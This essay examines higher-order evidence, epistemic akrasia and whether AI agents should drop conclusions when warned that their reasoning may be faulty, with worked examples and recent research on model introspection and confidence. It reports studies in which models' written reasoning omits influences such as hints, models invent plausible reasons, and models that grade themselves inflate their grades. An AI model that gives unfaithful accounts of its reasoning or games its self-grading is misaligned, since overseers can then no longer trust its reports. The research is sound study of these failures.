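In one study, dogs stopped following a person's pointing after that person had repeatedly pointed to an empty container, but they followed a new person. The dogs may have judged the first person unreliable, or they may have stopped associating that person's pointing with food, because each empty container was a rebutting defeater. In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) argue that no experiment can distinguish these explanations if the animals learn about the bad source by seeing it fail repeatedly. They add that the same objection arguably applies to *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*,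 by Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, because the later evidence there overrides the earlier evidence instead of undermining it.

A stricter test would make the source unreliable in one setting and check whether the animal ignores that source the first time it appears in another. The same test would be useful for language models, since Park and colleagues' retraction training carried over only slightly from one task to others.

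### How well people and models know their own reasons

An agent that has no stored link to its grounds might still work out what they were by introspection. The best-known evidence that people are bad at this is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have affected their choice.

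Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by observing how they made it. Such an explanation is correct only when the plausible cause is the real one. An agent that explained its beliefs this way would not discover that it got a client's Mill Street address from a bad directory, since the plausible source of a client's address is the client.

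In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes between the information a language model contains, the information that affects which conclusions it keeps, and the information its self-assessment can draw on. Recent experiments suggest that these can differ.

Models contain information about their errors that doesn't appear in their answers. As Agolli recounts, Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right. For one model and one set of questions, the classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 85% of the time, compared with 74% for asking the model whether its answer was true and 50% for guessing. The classifiers did much worse on sets of questions they hadn't been trained on, so an operator can't assume that one trained on addresses would also catch wrong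 opening hours.

Some of this internal information affects what models do. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. The model readily changed its answer on receiving contrary advice if its confidence was below a certain threshold, and abruptly became resistant above it. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reported causal evidence that internal representations of confidence also drive a model's decisions to decline a question. But Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that built Tether, found that models' stated confidence did not guide those decisions, even when penalties for mistakes made declining the best choice. A model's stated doubts may therefore poorly predict which conclusions it will abandon.

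Models have had limited success in direct tests of introspection. Lindsey (2025) inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a model and asked the model about its internal state. The most capable models succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions, and Lindsey concluded that "failures of introspection remain the norm". If an agent noticed unsound beliefs at that rate and was 90% confident in a belief, noticing nothing wrong would raise its confidence only to 91.8%, though detecting an inserted concept is a different task from detecting a bad reason. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same behaviour could, but only on simple tasks.

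Most of these results concern whether an answer is correct. Agolli points out that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and that no study has yet measured an internal signal of whether the reasoning was sound. If the assistant sensed that the Mill Street address was doubtful, it could check the address, but it couldn't tell from that doubt alone that the address came from the directory.

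The reasoning that many models now write out before they answer can omit what influenced the answer, even though it seems to offer a more direct record. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

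A memory system that built its dependency records from such reasoning would usually leave the hint out. If the expert later turned out to be a fraud, nothing in the records would connect the fraud to the answer.

### No record, an unused record and an invented reason

An assistant that can't say correctly why it believes the Mill Street address may be in one of three situations. It may have no record of the source, as when a summary drops the email. It may have a record that it doesn't consult. Or it may have made up a plausible reason, for instance that the address came from the signed contract. Suppose the address really came from the directory:

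| What the assistant has | It learns that the directory is unreliable | It learns that the contract is a forgery |
|---|---|---|
| No record of the source | Keeps the address | Keeps the address |
| A record naming the directory, which it doesn't consult | Keeps the address | Keeps the address |
| An invented reason naming the contract | Keeps the address | Drops the address |

The assistant should doubt the address in the middle column but has no reason to doubt it in the last. It makes the same mistake whether it has no record or doesn't use the one it has. A better search would help if it has the record, but without one it would have to find new evidence for the address. Searching isn't always enough, because an agent can have the right records in view and still fail to connect them, as happened in the Tether experiments.

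An invented reason does more damage than a missing one because it makes the agent respond to the wrong evidence. If the source it names is unrelated to the real one, evidence against that source is as likely to arrive when the belief is true as when it is false. The detection rate then equals the false-alarm rate, and the absence of such evidence gives no support to the belief. The agent is also less likely to look for the real source, since it seems to have one already. If it saves the invented reason as a dependency record, a reason maintenance system will process the false link just as it would a true one.

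On Sturgeon's account, an assistant that sincerely believed it got the address from the contract would be right to ignore the news about the directory, and right to drop the address if the contract proved to be a forgery. That may be a fair judgement of the assistant, but the assistant would still send couriers to made-up addresses.

An operator can test an assistant's stated reason by changing the source it cites and checking whether the answer changes, as Abbas, Zia and Windridge did when they replaced facts in the passages that models cited. Asking the assistant again won't reveal whether the reason is invented, because it can repeat the same plausible explanation. If the operator edits the contract to name another street and the assistant still answers "Mill Street", the contract can't have been its only reason. The contract may still have played a part, since an assistant with two good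 reasons for the address would give the same answer after losing one.

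## Should an agent drop a conclusion when it judges its own reasoning faulty?

An agent can know all its reasons for a conclusion and still learn that it has probably misjudged them. Suppose an AI assistant reads a long email thread about a client with three offices and concludes that the contract should go to the Mill Street office. A monitoring program then warns that the assistant is usually wrong when it draws conclusions from threads this long. The warning doesn't mention Mill Street or point to any mistake. The assistant has read this thread correctly, but it can't tell that the warning is misleading.

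Evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound is called higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

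Aisha's situation differs from ordinary undercutting. Someone who learns that red lamps are shining on a wall can still think they responded sensibly to how the wall looked, but Aisha has to doubt whether her readings ever supported her conclusion. She would have the same doubt if she had concluded she was short of fuel. A colleague on the ground with the same readings would have no reason to share her doubt.

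### Three responses to a misleading warning

On the defeat view, Aisha should stop believing that she has enough fuel. That seems prudent, since setting off across the Pacific with a plane full of passengers would be reckless. But her gauges and maps haven't changed, and if they entailed that she had enough fuel before she checked her altitude, they still do. The view's defenders therefore have to explain why she should set good evidence aside. They answer that she could otherwise dismiss any warning with a circular argument. She could argue that the readings show there is enough fuel and that she concluded there is enough fuel, so her reasoning must be fine.

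On the steadfast view, a pilot who has reasoned well should keep her belief and reject a warning that hypoxia may have impaired her reasoning. Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar position by arguing that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", so nobody can rationally hold a false belief about what rationality requires of them. This advice is hard to use because a pilot who really had hypoxia would feel just as sure that she had reasoned well.

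On the level-splitting view, Aisha may keep both beliefs, because the readings justify her belief about the fuel and the altitude justifies her belief that she has probably miscalculated. She would then believe something while judging that she isn't justified in believing it, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia. Coates argues in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* that this can be rational because there can be sufficient evidence for both beliefs.

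Sophie Horowitz objects that it would let Aisha dismiss any doubt. If she made many such calculations and believed every result, she could count each as a success and eventually conclude from this record that altitude never affects her.

Akrasia seems reasonable in some cases. Suppose Chloe glances at a clock with a minute hand but no markings, and the hand points to 20 minutes past. She can't see its exact position, so she should be most confident in 20 but give 19 and 21 some chance. Suppose also that the right response is always 50% confidence in the true position and 25% in each neighbour. Chloe is 50% confident in 20, as she should be. But she also thinks there is a 50% chance that the hand is at 19 or 21, in which case her confidence in 20 should be only 25%. On average, she expects the right confidence to be 37.5%, so she expects her own to be too high.

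Christensen concludes in *Epistemic Akrasia* that believing akratically is not a defect in itself. However, Chloe's clock case is unusual because she can predict a particular way in which the rational response will differ from the truth. Aisha can't make such a prediction, so Chloe's case doesn't show that Aisha should keep her belief.

### The case for obeying every warning

An agent may need a policy for handling warnings about its own reasoning before philosophers settle which view is right. Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Similarly, "believe what the evidence supports" would be an excellent plan for people who could follow it perfectly, but people who know their reasoning may be impaired might do better with a different plan.

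*Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, by Lasonen-Aarnio, gives the best argument for obeying warnings about one's own reasoning, even though Lasonen-Aarnio thinks a misleading warning need not destroy knowledge. In one example, Lobelia is staying in a mountain hut and correctly works out who committed a crime in a practice case. A doctor then wrongly tells her that she has hypoxia. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks that if Lobelia keeps her belief, she may still know who did it, but we can criticise the disposition behind her choice because it would also lead her to keep her belief in the many similar cases where the doctor is right.

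Lobelia would do better still if she gave up her belief only when the doctor was right, but people can't acquire that disposition. Lasonen-Aarnio compares her to climbers, who check their knots every time. Checking only after a mistake would be more efficient, but a climber who had noticed the mistake wouldn't need to check.

The choice is therefore between keeping every belief that is subject to such a warning and suspending judgement each time. If a false belief does more harm than a true belief or knowledge does good, suspending judgement is better whenever at least half of the beliefs are false. If the doctor is right 90% of the time, most of them will be false. The argument doesn't apply to every faint doubt. If Lobelia had learned only that there was a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping her belief might have been the better policy.

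### When the self-assessment lacks a signal

Agolli accepts this argument for an agent that really can't tell good warnings from bad ones, but argues that an AI agent might be able to. The part of the agent that decides whether to keep a conclusion may use an internal signal, such as its confidence level, that carries information about whether the reasoning was sound. When the agent assesses itself, it may have no access to this signal or to any record of how well it chooses which conclusions to keep. Agolli calls such an agent dissociated.

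Suppose a dissociated agent reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 100 conclusions came from sound reasoning and 900 did not. For simplicity, Agolli assumes that the sound conclusions are true and the others false. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one and scores nothing for dropping either. Its signal is present in 95% of the sound cases and 5% of the unsound ones.

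| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep those with the signal | 95 | 45 | +50 |

An agent without the signal could choose only between the first two policies and should drop everything, as Lasonen-Aarnio's argument implies. The dissociated agent does better by following its signal, although its self-assessment, which is based only on the record of the warnings, would rule out every conclusion the agent kept.

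Agolli then makes the self-assessment better informed by giving it a fallible check of the reasoning. The 1,000 cases now divide as follows:

| Signal | Check | Sound | Unsound | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Approves |
| Present | Not passed | 57 | 44 | Rejects |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | Approves |
| Absent | Not passed | 3 | 836 | Rejects |

The self-assessment is based only on the result of the check. It approves the 60 conclusions that pass, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the other 940, because only 60 of them are. This makes it right in 920 cases out of 1,000, only 20 more than if it rejected every conclusion.

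If a designer lets the self-assessment veto any conclusion that the agent would otherwise keep, the veto affects the 101 conclusions that have the signal but didn't pass the check. It removes 44 unsound conclusions and 57 sound ones, so the score falls from 50 to 37. The self-assessment is right 92% of the time overall, but only 44% of the time when its veto makes a difference. The agent disagrees with the self-assessment mostly when its own reasoning was sound, so the self-assessment is wrong unusually often in those cases.

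### How good the signal has to be

Let π be the share of warned conclusions that are sound, *v* the gain from keeping a sound one and *w* the loss from keeping an unsound one. Following the signal is better than dropping everything when:

*P*(signal | sound) / *P*(signal | unsound) > (1 − π)*w* / (π*v*)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the signal accompanies sound reasoning than unsound reasoning. In the example it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The right side is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the agent should follow the signal.

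To decide whether to use the veto, a designer has to repeat the calculation using only the 940 conclusions that the self-assessment rejects. Of these, 60 are sound, which raises the threshold to about 14.7. The signal's ratio is still 19, which exceeds the threshold, so the veto does harm.

The margin is small, however, and it depends on equal weights, which Agolli explicitly assumes. If keeping an unsound conclusion lost about 1.3 times as many points as keeping a sound one gained, the threshold would exceed 19 and the veto would help. If it lost twice as many, the agent would score 5 without the veto and 36 with it. Lasonen-Aarnio assumes that a false belief does more harm than a true one does good, and a signed contract sent to the wrong office might do far more. The example shows that a generally reliable self-assessment may not warrant a veto, but an operator would need measurements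 to know whether a particular one does.

### Checking disputed conclusions

An agent can respond to criticism without dropping its conclusion. Suppose it also has to report its conclusions to others, and it gains or loses a point for an unchecked report in the same way. It can give up 0.2 points to verify the reasoning first and withhold the report if the reasoning was unsound.

| Conclusions kept because of the signal | Report unchecked | Check first |
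|---|---|---|
| 39 that the self-assessment approves | 37 | 30.2 |
| 101 that the self-assessment rejects | 13 | 36.8 |

Checking a conclusion is worthwhile when its chance of being unsound exceeds 20%. The agent should therefore report the conclusions its self-assessment approved at once and check the others. This earns 73.8 points, compared with 50 for reporting all 140 unchecked and 67 for checking them all. The self-assessment's objections help the agent decide what to check, but withdrawing conclusions because of them lowers the score.

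Agolli turns this into a principle called Comparative Authority. When an agent judges the reasoning behind a conclusion faulty, it has reason to examine that conclusion. A designer should make the agent withdraw the conclusion on that basis only with evidence that doing so makes it better at separating sound reasoning from unsound among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. The office assistant could go on using Mill Street to estimate the delivery price, but should ask the client before handing over the contract. Checking before acting also limits the harm from serious mistakes, if a reliable check exists.

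The agent doesn't have to be akratic to get this result. Agolli acknowledges that it would score just as well if it suspended judgement on whether the conclusion was justified and kept a "check this" flag. The argument is therefore stronger against the veto than in defence of akrasia.

Whether the akratic agent is rational depends partly on whether its signal counts as evidence. Graf allows that someone can have evidence they couldn't become aware of by reflecting. If the signal is such evidence, and is strong enough to justify the conclusion despite the warning, then the self-assessment is missing one of the agent's grounds. Even a supporter of the defeat view could then say that the agent should revise the self-assessment. If the signal is only a reliable mechanism, the veto still lowers the score, but philosophers can dispute whether the agent is rational to resist it.

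### Do language models have such a signal?

Agolli doesn't claim that any current model is dissociated. Some of the closest evidence is in Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues' (2025) *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then made up another model with a stated accuracy and told Gemma that this model had chosen the other latitude.

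By Bayes' rule, the model should have switched only if it was less confident than the adviser was accurate. When the researchers hid its first answer from it, it switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model usually switched |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information, yet the model usually switched to such an adviser's answer unless it was at least 77% confident in its own. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. So an internal signal does affect which answers this model keeps, as Agolli's argument requires, but the model used it poorly.

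The model also changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (13.1% of cases) than when it was hidden (32.5%). Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence even when it received no advice. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, though, seeing it did not make the model less likely to switch. An agent that rereads its own notes may therefore keep a conclusion because the conclusion is its own, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

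Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence causes a model's decisions or only accompanies them. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to decline. Gemma 3 27B declined less often when they strengthened the internal activity associated with confidence, and more often when they weakened it.

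In all four models, the confidence a model stated when asked also helped predict whether it would decline, even after the researchers accounted for the confidence implied by its answer probabilities. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding, which Agolli cites, that stated confidence didn't guide such decisions. If stated confidence reflects self-assessment, the two parts of Agolli's agent may be less separate in real models than in the example.

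Both experiments measured confidence that an answer was correct, not that the reasoning was sound. If the assistant misread the thread but happened to choose the right office, a signal of correctness would lead it to keep the lucky answer. An operator might not mind that for a single delivery, but the assistant would probably misread other threads the same way.

Agolli proposes a test to separate the two. Researchers would collect investigations whose soundness they already knew, including true conclusions from bad reasoning and false conclusions from good reasoning. They would add warnings and measure the signal's likelihood ratio among the conclusions that the self-assessment rejected. They would also change the signal and check whether the agent's decision to keep a conclusion changed while its self-assessment stayed the same. Then they would change the warning source's record, which should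 affect the self-assessment but not the decision when the signal is strong.

That pattern would also help show that the agent has two conflicting attitudes. A model that asserts a conclusion in reply to one prompt and calls it unjustified in reply to another may only be responding to the difference in wording. To count as believing the conclusion, the model should also use it as a premise in later reasoning and act on it.

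### Is the agent vindicating itself?

A critic could say that the dissociated agent repeats the mistake Horowitz describes, because it trusts its conclusions over a warning that they are unreliable. Agolli replies that the case for trusting the signal comes from comparing the agent's past decisions with the facts. Aisha would have real evidence if she measured the fuel left in the tank after each flight, but she would be arguing in a circle if she counted each calculation as correct because she believed it.

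This is a good reply, but the measurements have to come from similar conditions. Hypoxia might impair both Aisha's ability to calculate and her sense of when she has calculated well. A very long thread might likewise disrupt both the assistant's reading and its signal, so a good record on short threads wouldn't show that the signal still worked. Agolli accepts that the evidence that the signal is reliable must hold up against the warning.

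### Why agreement is a poor goal

Instead of using a veto, a designer might reward an agent whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree. Agolli objects that the same conflict can require revising either the conclusion or the self-assessment. Suppose an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. The agent correctly rejects the conclusion in its self-assessment but keeps it anyway. From the outside, this agent looks just like a dissociated agent defending a sound conclusion.

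To make the point precise, Agolli compares two groups of 1,000 warned cases. Each contains 100 sound conclusions. In both groups the self-assessment rejects everything and the agent keeps 140 conclusions, so the amount of conflict is identical:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound conclusions among the 140 kept | 95 | 45 |
| Score without a veto | +50 | −50 |
| Score with a veto | 0 | 0 |
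| Correct self-assessments | 900 | 900 |
| Correct self-assessments if they copy the agent's decisions | 950 | 850 |

Dropping a conclusion when the agent judges its own reasoning faulty makes the agent worse in group A and better in group B. Copying the conclusion into the self-assessment makes the self-assessment better in group A and worse in group B. Either change would earn a reward for agreement in either group, so training could damage whichever part was working.

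No study has trained a model specifically to make its beliefs agree with its self-assessments, but Agolli cites related failures. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models reviewing their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Africa and Ting (2025) found that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

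Agolli recommends that the self-assessment use the signal, or the agent's record of keeping sound conclusions, in addition to its own checks. In the 1,000-case example, a self-assessment that used the signal would approve the 101 disputed conclusions, since 56% of them are sound. The conflict would disappear, and the agent would keep the same 140 conclusions. It should still record which ones passed the self-assessment's own checks, because 97% of those are sound and the rest are worth verifying.

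Better self-assessment can also increase conflict between an agent's conclusions and its judgments of its own reasoning. If the auditing agent learned to spot the problem with the identifiers before it learned to drop the conclusion, it would for a time hold a conclusion whose reasoning it judged faulty. An operator who measured progress by the number of conflicts would mistake this improvement for a fault.
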